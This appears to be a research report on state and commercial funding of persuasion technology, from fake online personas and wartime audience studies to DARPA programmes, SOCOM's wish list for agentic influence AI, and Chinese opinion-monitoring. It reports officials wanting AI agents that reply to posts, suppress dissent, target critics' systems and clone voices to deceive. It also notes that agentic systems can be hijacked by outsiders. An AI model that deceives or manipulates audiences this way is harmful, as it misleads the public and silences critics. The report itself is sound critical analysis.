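The Intercept's *The Pentagon Wants to Use AI to Create Deepfake Internet Users* (October 2024) describes a 76-page wish list from Joint Special Operations Command, which runs the military's most secretive missions. It quotes officials as wanting technology to "generate convincing online personas for use on social media platforms", including faces and video of people who do not exist. The stated purpose this time was to gather information from public forums, not to persuade anyone, so not all spending on false identities should be counted as spending on propaganda. But software built to gather information could also be used to persuade, which is Khlaaf's objection to separating defensive tools from offensive ones.

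Neither document proves that the command bought anything. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, describes the 2023 paper as a call for commercial bids to fill future gaps in what the military can do. Neither request gives a supplier's name, a price or a contract number, the details that show the 2010 notice led to a purchase.

The wording still indicates that the technology came before the request. Officials who ask for the next generation of deepfakes assume a current one exists, and the technology was already familiar enough to have a popular nickname. The 2023 announcement was at least an invitation to develop something, unlike the 2010 notice. If an award followed, the money may have brought forward an improved or more specialised version, but it did not start deepfake technology.

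### The private market in false accounts

Spammers, sellers of fake reviews, and click farms, which sell likes and follows in bulk, also need false identities, so governments were never the only ones who wanted them. By March 2011 Facebook had a special team to handle reports of false names, a spokesman told The Washington Times, so invented users were already a routine problem.

Most of these businesses need much cruder tools than the squadron ordered. A fake review works if the reader believes one paragraph about a hotel. A click farm's accounts don't have to post any writing, and a spammer who expects a platform to delete an account next week has little reason to invent a personal history for it. Marketing tools that manage many profiles are more like the 2010 software, but the profiles normally belong to real brands that don't want to hide.

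Some private users need fake identities that last. A romance fraudster may keep one up for months, and a company's investigators may want to join a closed forum unnoticed. There are also signs of private interest around the 2010 purchase. Raw Story found a job advertisement in which Ntrepid claimed customers in the public and private sectors. HBGary Federal, a security firm that had registered interest in the contract, had built software that Raw Story called "eerily similar". It is unclear whether HBGary Federal built this software before the notice appeared or in the hope of winning the work.

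Commercial use probably came first if persona management is defined broadly, because spammers and sellers of fake reviews had no reason to wait for the Air Force. A narrower definition requires lasting characters with consistent life histories. The squadron's notice firmly dates state demand for these, and the obvious commercial uses don't need them. This gives some support to the view that the state steers the technology, and weaker support to the view that the state speeds it up. An earlier private product with the same features would remove the support for both views.

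Apart from the personas themselves, most of what the squadron needed was ready-made. It could pick the concealment from a catalogue, and the personas were meant for ordinary online services that other people had built. Costs of War's *The Militarization of Social Media Platforms* (2025) also reports that major militaries have often bought hardware and software for online propaganda and surveillance from Silicon Valley over 25 years. According to Lawfare, a more recent Pentagon campaign seems to have got its tens of millions of views from paid advertising on major platforms, not from fake accounts.

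### The missing records

The most useful missing document is Ntrepid's winning proposal. It would probably show whether the firm was adapting a program it already had or offering to write a new one, and which clients it had done similar work for. Swartz asked the Air Force for the proposal in April 2011, along with the firm's correspondence, anything it had delivered and any plans for using the software. The Air Force said it had received the request on 17 August and promised a response by 1 September.

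Requests for records on Earnest Voice have moved slowly. In *Operation Earnest Voice* (2011), Swartz asked Central Command for its guidelines, contracts and plans, and the command closed the case after his death in January 2013. That July, in *Operation Earnest Voice documents*, Shawn Musgrave (2013) asked for every contract under the operation. Central Command referred him to the Air Force wing at MacDill, which said it had none. The Ntrepid contract came from the same base, so the most likely explanation is that nobody had filed it under the operation's name.

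Central Command also told The Black Vault in 2013 that the 13 pages it had found on the operation were entirely classified. It released part of them in December 2022, after a review the site requested in 2018. The Black Vault lists a further release of 145 pages in 2023. Records about the newer technology may take as long. A request to Central Command about deepfakes had received only an interim letter as of July 2023, according to MuckRock's *Deep fake technology*.

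Military files could show what the government paid for, but not whether someone else had paid for it earlier. Establishing that would require dated evidence about the private market, such as Anonymizer's product manuals and customer lists from before June 2010, or court files that describe the software behind an early fake-review or spam business. For the 2023 and 2024 requests, it would require a contract that cites one of them and a description of what the supplier was already selling when it signed.

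## Who paid for audience modelling, from wartime experiments to simulated populations

Armed forces were studying how audiences respond to messages almost 70 years before the Air Force sought persona software. If government money started any branch of persuasion technology, it was most likely audience modelling. This history is also easier to check, because many of the scientists who received the money were academics who published their findings.

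### The Army's film experiments

In 1942 the US War Department began showing recruits *Why We Fight*, a series of propaganda films by the Hollywood director Frank Capra. The Army brought in Carl Hovland, a Yale psychologist, to find out whether the films worked. He published the results with Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield in *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949).

In the basic design, some units saw a film and similar units did not, then both groups filled in the same anonymous questionnaire. The researchers presented the questionnaire as a general survey so that the men would not connect it with the film. Both groups had heard the same news and barracks talk, so any difference in their answers was probably due to the film.

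*The Battle of Britain* taught facts well. Of the men who had seen it, 78 per cent knew that the British had protected their planes on the ground by scattering them around the airfields, compared with 21 per cent of the men who had not seen it. The film changed some opinions about the battle, but by smaller amounts. The Army showed it to make the men more willing to fight, and it had almost no effect on that. After nine weeks the men had forgotten many of the facts, but on some questions they had moved further towards the film's point of view, a delayed response that Hovland called the "sleeper effect".

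Another experiment is closer to modern audience modelling. The researchers played soldiers one of two radio talks, both arguing that Japan would fight on for at least two years after Germany's defeat. One talk gave only the arguments for a long war, and the other also mentioned those against. Among men who had expected a short war, the two-sided talk produced a net shift of 48 per cent towards a longer estimate, compared with 36 per cent for the one-sided talk. Among men who already expected a long war, the one-sided talk produced a net shift of 52 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for the two-sided talk. A sender who knew what a group already believed could therefore choose the more persuasive version for that group.

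Audience research predated the Army's work. George Gallup had been running it for the advertising agency Young & Rubicam since 1932. The Army tested some films with a device that Paul Lazarsfeld, a sociologist, and Frank Stanton of the broadcaster CBS had built for radio. Listeners pressed one button when they liked a passage and another when they didn't. Unlike any broadcaster, though, the Army could sort thousands of men into comparable groups and make them watch. It was also interested in beliefs unrelated to buying anything.

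### Simpson's claim about the early field

In *Science of Coercion* (1994), Christopher Simpson, a journalism scholar at American University, made the boldest case for the state's importance to communication research. He estimated that in the early 1950s the US government spent $7 million to $13 million a year on university and think-tank studies of communication, including surveys of foreign opinion and research into the effects of propaganda. He found that military, intelligence and propaganda agencies supplied more than 75 per cent of the annual budgets of several leading centres, including Lazarsfeld's bureau at Columbia, Hadley Cantril's institute at Princeton, and the MIT centre where the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool worked. Simpson concluded that without government money, communication research might not have become a separate academic field in that decade.

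The agencies' share of a budget cannot prove that the research would not have happened without them. Private money had supported the same people earlier. Lazarsfeld's bureau grew out of a radio project that the Rockefeller Foundation began funding in 1937, and a magazine publisher paid for his best-known study of how opinions spread, in Decatur, Illinois. Without the agencies, the field might have been smaller, developed more slowly, and focused more on American consumers than on foreign voters.

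Other historians object that Simpson portrays the researchers too much as employees. Universities were changing anyway, as a new generation arrived and disciplines began to mix, and some of the government-supported work was original and good. Much of it also found that mass media rarely changed minds directly, which disappointed anyone who hoped for a science of coercion. Simpson's narrower point, that government was a very large customer at a formative time, is hard to dispute. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, says wartime research on foreign morale played a substantial part in establishing communications as a scholarly field.

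### Simulmatics and the 480 voters

Ed Greenfield, an advertising executive and a lifelong Democrat, founded the Simulmatics Corporation in 1959 to predict how voters would behave. He recruited behavioural scientists, including Pool. They fed 100,000 Gallup and Roper surveys into a computer and sorted the respondents into 480 types, such as "Midwestern, rural, Protestant, lower income, female", according to *The Anti-Democratic Origins of Voter Prediction*, The New Republic's review of Jill Lepore's history of the company.

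For each type, the scientists recorded past answers on 52 groups of issues. They then made assumptions about how a particular issue would move each type, and the computer did the arithmetic. To estimate what would happen if religion dominated the 1960 election, for example, they moved some Protestant Democrats to Nixon, according to how many had given anti-Catholic answers, and some Catholic Republicans to Kennedy. Finally, they combined the types in proportion to their numbers in each state. Pool and Robert Abelson reported in 1961 that the simulated state results had a correlation of 0.82 with the real ones, where 1 would be a perfect match.

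The first customer was the Democratic Party, which gave Simulmatics a trial contract in May 1959, according to getAbstract. The company went on to advise Kennedy's campaign, but its value to him is doubtful, since Lepore found that many of its recommendations repeated what his advisers already thought. Greenfield also sought business from consumer brands, and Lepore names Young & Rubicam and the *New York Times* among the clients in *IF THEN*. The newspaper cancelled its contract after some buggy trials, Digital Trends reports.

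The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, now DARPA, later asked Simulmatics how its methods might help against insurgents, and in 1966 hired it to study opinion in South Vietnam. Simulmatics opened an office in Saigon, interviewed villagers and soldiers, and tried to draw up psychological profiles of them. It was the company's most profitable work, but The New Republic concludes that it "produced virtually nothing". The American staff did not learn Vietnamese, and they told their interpreters so little about the project that interviews often went off track. After allegations of negligence and fraud, the Pentagon closed the project in 1967, and the company went bankrupt three years later.

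In a passage quoted in NextDraft's *Sham Wow*, Lepore writes that many of Greenfield's recruits had trained in psychological warfare. The government had therefore contributed indirectly to the company by helping to train its scientists, before an advertising man and a political party got the product started. The military bought the product several years later and got very little for its money.

The Army also paid academics directly. In 1964 it began Project Camelot, a study of how to predict and influence social change in foreign countries. The Special Operations Research Office, an Army-funded institute at American University, ran the project, which drew on earlier work by Pool and some of his colleagues. Rohde (2007) writes in *Counterinsurgency on Contract* that by early 1965, people in military-funded research seemed close to combining military and scholarly work seamlessly. Academics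 in South America then learned that the Army was funding Camelot, and the Pentagon cancelled it in July 1965.

Forty years later, the Pentagon was still trying to model foreign societies better. A 2006 report for the defence secretary's office found major weaknesses in the military's ability to do so and recommended much more investment, according to MITRE's *Progress and Promise* (2013). A dedicated sociocultural modelling programme followed from 2008 to 2013.

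### Target audience analysis

Soldiers who plan influence activities have their own method of audience modelling, target audience analysis. It needs no computer. The US Army's 2007 manual on the psychological operations process has planners begin with a behaviour they want, because a behaviour is easier to count than an attitude. Suppose that a commander wants farmers to report unexploded shells instead of moving them. The analysis then goes roughly as follows:

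1. Planners define the audience narrowly. "Farmers" is too broad, but "people who plough near the old front line" may do.
2. They ask whether this group is able to do what the commander wants. People without telephones may have no way to make a report.
3. They list the conditions behind the present behaviour. Perhaps the planting season is short and the disposal team takes a week to arrive.
4. They work out which needs and wants arise from those conditions, such as a clear field and safe children. The manual calls these "vulnerabilities".
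5. They judge how open the group is to persuasion, given the risks and rewards and whether the behaviour fits its values.
6. They find out which media reach the group and which of them it trusts.
7. They choose a main argument, together with actions that make it credible, such as sending the disposal team sooner.
8. They decide what to measure. Here it could be the number of reports each month, before and after the campaign.

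An advertising planner would recognise most of this. The military version differs mainly in its audience, which may live in a war zone where polling is dangerous and an honest answer can get somebody killed. Governments have also bought the method from contractors, including SCL. The assessment of US propaganda in Afghanistan that Wilde quoted suggests that military units do not always do the analysis well.

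Steps 3 to 6 require the most local knowledge and are the ones software might speed up. DARPA has spent much of its money in this area on related problems.

### DARPA's programmes of 2011

DARPA's *Social Media in Strategic Communication (SMISC)* (2011), a call for research proposals, set out four goals: to track how ideas and deceptive messages spread, to recognise organised persuasion campaigns, to identify the participants and measure the effects, and to help counter an adversary's messages. DARPA expected to spend $42 million over about three years. Rand Waltzman, who created and managed the programme, puts the eventual total at about $50 million. He adds in *The Story Behind the DARPA Social Media in Strategic Communication (SMISC) Program* that it led to more than 200 published papers and supported no classified work.

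Most of the easily found results concern detection. Indiana University's *DARPA award* describes a $2 million grant for a system to detect online persuasion campaigns. In a 2015 DARPA contest, six teams looked for automated accounts that were trying to sway a Twitter debate about vaccination. *The DARPA Twitter Bot Challenge* (Subrahmanian et al., 2016) reports that a team from SentiMetrix found all 39 of them. Engadget's *DARPA funded studies to see how you use social networks* (2014) reports that DARPA-funded researchers worked with several large platforms, including Facebook and Reddit, and told reporters they had used only public data.

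The fourth goal went beyond detection. DARPA listed "automated content generation" and bots among the relevant technologies. It also wanted a closed network of perhaps 2,000 to 5,000 volunteers, in which a test team would run its own influence operations, and it required the software teams to develop measures of how well such operations worked. DARPA's later summary, *SMISC*, describes the purpose as countering deception with truthful information, but anyone who wants to send messages, truthful or not, needs to know which ones work. RPI (Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute) describes another SentiMetrix project, which was to forecast how far a message would travel and use game theory to work out how to counteract its spread.

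In 2011, DARPA also announced *Narrative Networks*, which was about why stories persuade. DARPA asked for theories of how narratives work, studies of their effects on the brain, and models that could forecast their influence twice as well as existing methods. It also wanted sensors that could detect a person's reaction, preferably from a distance and without the person noticing. DARPA planned two phases of 18 months each, with an optional third, but gave no total budget.

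This programme was much closer to persuasion. DARPA wanted to prevent violence and generate "positive behavioral outcomes, such as building trust". DARPA's summary, *Narrative Networks*, also lists better treatment for post-traumatic stress. One grant, to Steve Corman's team at Arizona State University, was titled "Toward Narrative Disruptors and Inductors", according to a DARPA grant document. Presumably, an inductor would help a story take hold and a disruptor would stop it.

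The published research was more modest than the call. In *Characterizing donation behavior from psychophysiological indices of narrative experience* (2015), which carries a disclaimer on DARPA's behalf, researchers measured people's bodily responses to a story and then gave them a chance to donate to charity. The responses helped to explain who gave. The researchers called for replication. They could not say whether changing those responses would make people give more, and a reliable way to change behaviour would need that causal link.

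DARPA suggested that teams test their forecasts on advertising, films or public relations campaigns. Sales and ticket receipts provided the outcomes needed to test a model, whereas a campaign against insurgents may produce nothing as easy to count.

### INCAS and the two uses of a prediction

DARPA separated detection from persuasion more firmly in 2020 with INCAS (Influence Campaign Awareness and Sensemaking), a programme to help analysts detect and track foreign influence campaigns. Kettler (2020), in *INfluence Campaign Awareness & Sensemaking (INCAS)*, told bidders that the focus was "on sensemaking, not countering influence operations". DARPA's *Influence Campaign Awareness and Sensemaking (INCAS) Frequently Asked Questions* (2020) ruled out active engagement with target populations and "what if" simulations, and limited the programme to campaigns that affect people outside the United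 States. DARPA planned to spend $59.5 million over four years, according to The Washington Times (2021).

DARPA (2021) announced that one group of researchers would find signs of influence in posts, such as outrage or an appeal to sacred values. Another would segment the people who responded and infer their worldviews from what they did online. A third, led by Uncharted Software, would build tools for analysts to link messages with responses over time. Lockheed Martin would supply the data, and the University of Maryland would run the tests.

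Kettler set numerical targets as F-scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall with both misses and false alarms. The software had to score above 0.8 at finding influence messages in the first phase and above 0.9 in the second. For demographic traits such as age, the targets were 0.85 and then 0.9. For worldviews and values they were only 0.7 and 0.75, which suggests that DARPA expected these to be harder to infer. These targets don't show how well the contractors' software performed.

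The evaluation plan illustrates Khlaaf's point that defensive and offensive tools are hard to separate. Testers would give the software a type of message and check whether it could predict which people responded. They would then give it a segment of the population and check whether it could predict the kinds of message those people respond to. An analyst can use the second prediction to see who is vulnerable to a foreign campaign, but a propagandist could also use it to choose a message. Kettler told The Washington Times that agencies could use the tools to help spread American narratives, though he said DARPA would not decide how the government used them.

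DARPA was already funding simulation through SocialSim, another programme that Kettler managed. In 2017 the agency had asked for ways to simulate how information spreads online as part of that programme, according to DSIAC's *DARPA Targets Social Media to Root-Out Enemy Disinformation and Propaganda* (2017). So the exclusion of "what if" questions from INCAS does not show that DARPA had no interest in them.

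### Language models as survey respondents

Simulmatics could only reuse answers that pollsters had already collected, whereas a language model can generate answers to questions that nobody has put to the public. The researcher gives the model a description of a person, including details such as age, region, religion and party, and tells it to answer as that person would. Repeating this with thousands of descriptions that match the makeup of the real population produces a simulated poll in minutes. Some researchers also build a "digital twin" of a particular individual from that person's earlier answers.

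Peng, Gui, Merlau and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, compared members of a US survey panel with their digital twins in 19 studies. The twins matched individual answers with about 75 per cent accuracy, but personas with only demographic details were just as accurate. The correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's was only about 0.2, although the detailed personal information did improve it. Accuracy can be high when correlation is low because a model that gives everybody a typical answer will often be nearly right, while revealing little about how one person differs from the next.

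The twins were less accurate on political questions than on social ones, and less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or views far from the centre. A military planner is more likely than a consumer-goods company to care about poor or radical audiences. The planner's audience also usually lives abroad, in places where there may be few surveys to check the model against.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann, Lupo and colleagues, 2025) tested how well many models reproduced the spread of answers in 20 human datasets. The best model scored 40.8, where 100 is a perfect match. Models had particular trouble with specific demographic groups. Larger models did better, so the models of late 2026 would probably score higher, but greater general ability will not necessarily fix the errors about groups that write little online.

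Average effects may be easier to predict than individual answers. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 survey experiments on Americans, many of which tested whether a text changed opinions. Its predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.85. If that holds for other audiences, a sender could discard weak messages before showing them to anyone, without an accurate model of any one person.

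Commercial companies built the general models that this latest form of audience modelling depends on, and university researchers, including the marketing scholars behind the twin study, have done much of the testing. US Special Operations Command has since asked for models of entire societies, but the basic technique was already public by then, so the state appears to be a customer in this case.

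### Who borrowed from whom

Advertisers had been sorting people by more than age and income long before DARPA did. In the 1970s the company Claritas divided American neighbourhoods into 40 lifestyle clusters, using census data that the government had already paid to collect. In 1978 the research institute SRI launched a system that grouped consumers by their values, and companies subscribed to it. Advertisers called this work "psychographics", the term DARPA later used for the worldviews it wanted to infer.

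Kettler acknowledged in his slides for bidders that analysts at the time segmented populations with "techniques and tools developed for marketing", and he cited research in which advertisements matched to personality raised clicks by 40 per cent and purchases by 50 per cent. According to DARPA's *Influence Campaign Awareness and Sensemaking*, however, such tools do little to explain or predict how people respond to geopolitical messages. A person's taste in cosmetics may reveal little about how they would react to a rumour about a US base. This gave DARPA a reason to pay for something that advertisers had not built, which is more consistent with the view that the state steers the technology than with the view that it speeds everything up.

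INCAS was to cost about $15 million a year. Meta, which sells advertising on Facebook and Instagram, spent more than $24 billion on research and development in 2021. Most of that had nothing to do with modelling audiences, but even one per cent of it would have been 16 times the annual INCAS budget. In the early 1950s, government spending would have compared much better with that of private companies.

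Methods have also passed from the military to business. During the war the sociologist Robert Merton interviewed soldiers about the Army's films, and his technique, the focused interview, became one of the sources of the marketing focus group. DARPA hoped for something similar with INCAS. Kettler told The Washington Times that commercial customers and academics would be able to use its algorithms for inferring people's values in their own tools. If any advertiser has used them, the product's documentation or source code might show it, since INCAS research was unclassified and the contractors had to deliver their code to DARPA.

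## US military programmes for automated influence

DARPA mostly funds research and does not run influence campaigns. The military commands that run them took an interest in generative AI soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and their requests now cover nearly every step of a campaign. Their known purchases are much narrower, mostly software that monitors social media and helps staff understand an audience. No publicly known contract clearly pays for a system that argues with people online by itself.

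### What Special Operations Command asked for

The most detailed request is in a Special Operations Command wish list that The Intercept reported on in August 2025. The list includes influence software alongside cameras, sensors and directed-energy weapons. Officials wanted a contractor to supply an agentic system, or several language models with specialised roles. One model might collect posts, another might draft replies, and a third might check the drafts against the commander's aims. The command hoped to buy within five to seven years, by about 2030 to 2032.

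The US military's interest in using AI for information operations predates ChatGPT. In 2020, General Richard Clarke, then head of US Special Operations Command, said these operations would need AI and machine learning because the military had to understand how adversaries and whole populations were thinking.

The 2025 document first calls for software to "scrape the information environment", which means collecting in bulk what people publish online. This is the least unusual item in the request, since brand-monitoring companies already do it for consumer goods firms. The software would then "analyze the situation". The document describes this step in only those three words, although every later step depends on it, because a program that mistakes sarcasm for support will respond to the wrong people.

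Next, the software would reply to posts with messages that fit the command's objectives, fast enough to "influence audiences in real time". Officials also wanted it to produce "source material" for friendly messages to cite. Central Command's fake accounts had already promoted bogus news articles, but automation would make the practice much cheaper. A reader who followed a link to check a claim might find an article written by the same software as the claim.

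Officials listed the ability to "suppress dissenting arguments" alongside the ability to reply, but did not explain what they meant by "suppress". They may have wanted to publish enough favourable posts to make critical ones hard to find, or to get the critical ones taken down. "Dissenting" is an odd word for enemy propaganda and would more naturally describe local journalists or citizens who disagree with the American position.

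The command wants the software to be able to "access profiles, networks, and systems" of people or groups who try to counter or discredit its messages, and to use that information to write messages aimed at them. Reading a public profile is routine, but getting into somebody's "systems" could mean breaking into a computer. The description covers a fact-checker who had exposed a false story as well as a Russian officer. Companies also write to individual critics, usually unhappy customers, but normally under their own names.

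Finally, officials wanted to test campaigns before running them. AI agents would imitate the members of a planning team, each with particular skills and personality traits, and the command would try out campaigns on "agent-based replicas of individuals and groups". Its eventual goal was to model entire societies so that planners could compare scenarios. The weak results for digital twins suggest that models of entire societies are a long way off, although choosing the better of two messages should be easier.

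The Intercept reported that the command's spokesman, Dan Lessard, cited the Pentagon's Responsible AI framework when he promised human oversight. He did not specify whether a person would approve each message or only set the aims. Officials wanted the software because they thought military staff were too slow to keep up online. Staff would still be the bottleneck if they had to approve every reply, but if they only set the aims, the software would decide what to say and to whom.

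Khlaaf also objected on technical grounds. She said researchers have shown how easily outsiders can compromise an agentic system and divert it from its task, so the command risks publishing material it never intended to. An adversary who noticed that a program was answering posts automatically would have good reason to try to compromise it.

### The RAND study

RAND published its study of how the Pentagon buys generative AI for influence work on 22 July 2025. The Irregular Warfare Technical Support Directorate, a Pentagon office that develops tools for irregular warfare, commissioned the study, according to The Sociable's *Pentagon looks to acquire generative AI for influence activities* (2025). The researchers interviewed 18 experts from the Pentagon, private companies and government research organisations, and held a workshop with 24 people from military influence organisations, according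 to the Information Professionals Association's *RAND Report Recommends Plan for DOD Influence Activities to Leverage Generative AI* (2025).

RAND found that the Department of Defense had not invested substantially in generative AI for influence work and had no department-wide plan for it. Units were buying piecemeal, so developers and operators had no common design to follow. Computing power and trained staff were scarce. Purchasing officials often had limited technical expertise, did not communicate well with the people who would use the tools, and had no standard criteria for comparing products.

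The people behind these findings all have some reason to call present funding inadequate. The sponsor develops such tools, most of the workshop participants would presumably like to have them, and the study's first-named author, Marcellino, makes the rivalry argument himself. RAND's brief gives no dollar figure for the investment, so "lack of" may mean very little money or just less than the users wanted. The missing plan is stronger evidence because it does not depend on anyone's view of how much money is enough.

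RAND's table of the routes that units were using to buy generative AI helps explain what they ended up with:

| Route | Attraction | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Software acquisition pathway, a formal process for buying software in stages | Requirements can change as the work goes on | Still slow, and needs a programme management structure |
| Other transaction agreements and similar deals | Fewer contract rules, and easier access to firms new to defence | Less transparency, and hard to turn into a permanent programme |
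| Partnerships with outside experts | Expert knowledge, and an easier move from prototype to use | Partners need shared priorities, and may have to share data and intellectual property |
| Buying commercial tools and adapting them in-house | Quick, with a short approval chain | Duplicate purchases and yearly renewals |

Units can acquire existing products most quickly. A unit that wants something new generally has to accept more paperwork or find a partner, which favours commercial software even when it does not quite meet the unit's needs. RAND also found that developers had few incentives to improve their existing tools, a sign that the military is a weak customer.

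Most of the needs that RAND recorded were more modest than those on the Special Operations Command list. They included quicker translation, a stand-alone laptop that could produce messages offline, and a way for fewer staff to make more content, according to passages of the full report quoted by The Sociable. One idea was a chatbot that would draw on public data to stand in for a target audience so that planners could try messages on it, a much smaller project than modelling a society. The researchers also warned that generative AI could make mistakes more damaging, for example if a campaign reached the wrong audience, harmed civilians or undermined American credibility.

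### Ghost Machine

Units also told RAND that they needed to clone voices, perhaps to imitate an enemy commander and persuade his troops to surrender. The Army already had a tool for this called Ghost Machine, which copies a person's voice from a short recording and uses it to speak whatever the user types. RAND gives it as an example of software that only influence staff need.

Nextgov's *How Army special operators use deepfakes and drones to train* (2024) describes a demonstration at Fort Liberty, North Carolina, in April 2024. A psychological operations instructor, who gave only his first name, Achilles, ran a program on a gaming laptop. In one prepared example, a fictional Chinese commander told his troops to surrender. Achilles, a native Spanish speaker, thought the program translated well into Spanish, but he could not say how accurate the Chinese was, so he would not know exactly what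 he was broadcasting in that language.

One contract machine-learning engineer built Ghost Machine in about six weeks. Its interface uses open-source software, and its voice cloning uses commercially available AI models. The main costs were hiring the engineer and training Achilles, who learned to design software on a course that special operations forces paid for. In this case, the military built on commercial technology rather than paying for a new kind of AI.

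In the 2010s, special operations soldiers broadcast family members' voices to encourage fighters to leave the Ugandan warlord Joseph Kony, but only with the speakers' help. Voice cloning makes it possible to do this without the speaker's consent. Commercial developers created the technology, and the Army applied it to military deception.

RAND describes Ghost Machine as a tool for operators to deceive and influence enemy soldiers, whereas Nextgov describes instructors using it to teach operators what cheap technology can do. It may serve both purposes, but all the public evidence of its use comes from training.

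### Contracts since 2023

The clearest series of purchases is of Argus, a program from the American company Accrete that collects and analyses social media posts and other public material. The Pentagon first used it in 2022. Accrete (2023) announced a contract with Special Operations Command to predict disinformation threats from social media. In 2024 the Army awarded Accrete a multi-million-dollar contract to improve the product for information operations, according to the Potomac Officers Club's *Accrete Secures US Army Contract to Boost Argus Social's Capabilities*.

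In March 2025 AFWERX, the Air Force's innovation arm, selected Accrete to receive $15 million. Accrete (2025) said it would use the money to add foreign social media platforms to Argus for Social Media Influence, a version of its Argus product, and to improve the product's predictions. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, lists Accrete among the 23 small businesses in that round. The funding is for firms that have made progress under an earlier small-business research award and need help getting a product into military use. The $15 million is about what DARPA planned to spend each year on INCAS.

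In August 2026, the Marine Corps bought a licence for the product, by then called Argus for Cognitive Advantage. Accrete says this version can divide an audience into segments and simulate how each will react to a message before its release, a job that used to take weeks. It also offers automated assessments of whether a mission worked. The announcement gives no accuracy figures for either feature. *Accrete Government Solutions for the Public Sector*, a page by the reseller Carahsoft, says customers can use the product to "shape campaigns".

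Over three years, the company's description of Argus has expanded from detecting other people's disinformation to testing the customer's own messages. This change supports Khlaaf's point about defence and offence. But the announcement lists no function for writing or posting messages, so people or other software would have to do that.

The Marine Corps deal was probably very small. GovContractFinder's *Accrete Argus for Social Media Intelligence* (2026) records a Marine Corps award of $132,300 at Quantico, Virginia, on 19 August. Intelligence Community News' *Accrete wins USMC contract for Argus* dates the company's announcement to 21 August, so the two are very likely the same purchase, although the award notice describes a competition and the company says it was the only bidder considered. If the price is right, the Marines paid enough to license a finished product but not to develop one,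 and less than a twentieth of what Ntrepid received for its persona software.

Other awards are at an earlier stage or only loosely related. Special Operations Command gave Aptima, an American research company, a first-phase small-business award to develop an AI system that tracks how narratives change and how audiences engage with them. *Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype* (2026) reports that the command also agreed in October 2026 to pay up to $7.5 million for a prototype of Omega, a program that drafts plans for military campaigns. Omega is planning software, not an influence tool, but the deal gives an idea of what the command will pay for an AI prototype. The far larger 2025 agreements with OpenAI and three other AI companies are too vaguely worded to count here.

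The command was still looking for AI agents in December 2025, when it asked firms about agentic AI modules for special operations (USSOCOM, 2025). Officials wanted to see the technology at an event in Florida the following April (CDO Magazine, 2025). Influence was not the stated focus. Rob McClintock, who manages intelligence programmes for the command's digital applications office, said in May 2026 that special operations units used generative AI "heavily" for tasks such as allocating resources and deploying forces, but were only "delving" into tactical uses (Defense One, 2026). Most of their tools still needed a connection to distant data centres, so running them on a stand-alone laptop, as RAND's participants had asked, remained a problem.

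The table sets the functions in the August 2025 request, and voice cloning, against what is publicly known about money and use.

| Function | Known funding | Known delivery or use |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering and analysing posts | Argus contracts from 2022 onwards; Aptima's research award | Accrete reports that the Pentagon has used Argus since 2022 |
| Replying to posts | None | None |
| Suppressing dissent | None | None |
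| Tailoring messages to critics | None | None |
| Testing on simulated audiences | AFWERX selection in 2025; Marine Corps licence in 2026 | Accrete sells a simulation feature, but nothing public shows how units use it |
| Cloning voices | One contractor and a soldier's training | Working by April 2024, and used in training |

The three empty rows do not prove that the military lacks such software. An award could be secret or have a vague title, and the command had given itself until about 2030 to buy the software. But those rows cover the functions that most worry critics, and so far the public evidence shows only that officials want them.

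### New capability or commercial models

Ghost Machine is the only one of these tools whose components are fully described, and they came from the open market. Argus is harder to judge because the announcements don't identify its underlying models. The company says its core technology, which records how experienced analysts work and applies that to new data, is proprietary. It could be a substantial invention or a layer of software around someone else's language model, though even such a layer could be valuable if it captured knowledge that a general chatbot lacks.

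Omega shows that a defence supplier does not have to depend on the big AI companies. The supplier's chief executive, Andy Markoff, said that Omega runs mainly on the firm's own small models, with a narrow role for outside language models. One reason is that small models can keep working when communications fail. Few advertisers share this military requirement, but meeting it makes software more robust without making it more persuasive.

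### Which view the purchases support

The record since 2023 fits the commercial view best. The military's one well-documented generative tool took six weeks to assemble from existing parts, its latest known Argus purchase cost about as much as an employee, and RAND found little investment overall. But RAND attributed this largely to the Pentagon having the wrong buying procedures and too few trained people. The Pentagon could fix both problems, so it may stop being a minor customer before the early 2030s.

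There is no public sign that the state has received covert or coercive features before other buyers, which would have to be true for the acceleration view to hold. The $15 million for Argus may have led to better audience predictions sooner, but advertisers want those too.

The rivalry argument explains some purchases better than others. Special Operations Command had a plain defensive reason to buy a disinformation detector in 2023. Countering Chinese propaganda is a much less obvious reason to buy software for looking into the lives of people who criticise American messages. Clarke was also calling for AI in 2020, five years before the reports about GoLaxy, although he already had reason to worry about Russia after its 2016 campaign.

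The evidence that the state changes the technology's direction is strongest in the requests, especially those about dissent and critics. The change is smaller in the products. Argus covers the Chinese platform Weibo and the Russian platform VKontakte, which matters to an American military planner, but a global cosmetics brand might also pay for Weibo coverage. A signed contract for any of the three functions with empty rows in the table would be much better evidence that the state steers development, particularly if the supplier had to build the feature from scratch.

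## China's public-opinion industry, with Russia and Israel for comparison

Few American purchases of influence software since 2023 are publicly known, and most of those are small. In China, thousands of government offices pay for software that tracks public opinion, and a large industry depends on their business. China is therefore the strongest case of state demand creating a market for such tools. However, most of the buyers are civilian, and most of the people they want to influence are Chinese.

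### How Chinese offices became regular customers

Chinese officials call a wave of online criticism a "public opinion incident". The Communist Party treats such incidents as a possible threat to its rule, as Ohlberg explains in *Outsourcing Influence* (2026), a study for the German Marshall Fund, a US foreign policy organisation. An official who fails to control one may lose their career. Software companies saw the opportunity early. GoLaxy, the company whose leaked papers Goldstein and Benson described, was selling a monitoring system to government and corporate clients by 2009. Its advertising used the 2008 Sanlu scandal over contaminated milk powder as an example of a crisis the system could help contain.

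In 2016 a central government directive made government units at every level responsible for responding promptly to public opinion incidents. Propaganda departments, police bureaus, universities, courts, hospitals and tax offices then routinely bought monitoring services. Even a tax office, which has no propaganda mission, now had to know quickly if people were complaining about it online. Companies sold these offices live tracking of social media and automatic warnings when criticism began to spread.

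ChinaFile's *Message Control* gives an example of the service from February 2020. The company Warming High-Tech had spent several days monitoring online mentions of Li Wenliang, the doctor whom police had punished for "spreading rumors" about COVID-19. Within hours of news of his death, the company's staff were writing up the public's grief and anger.

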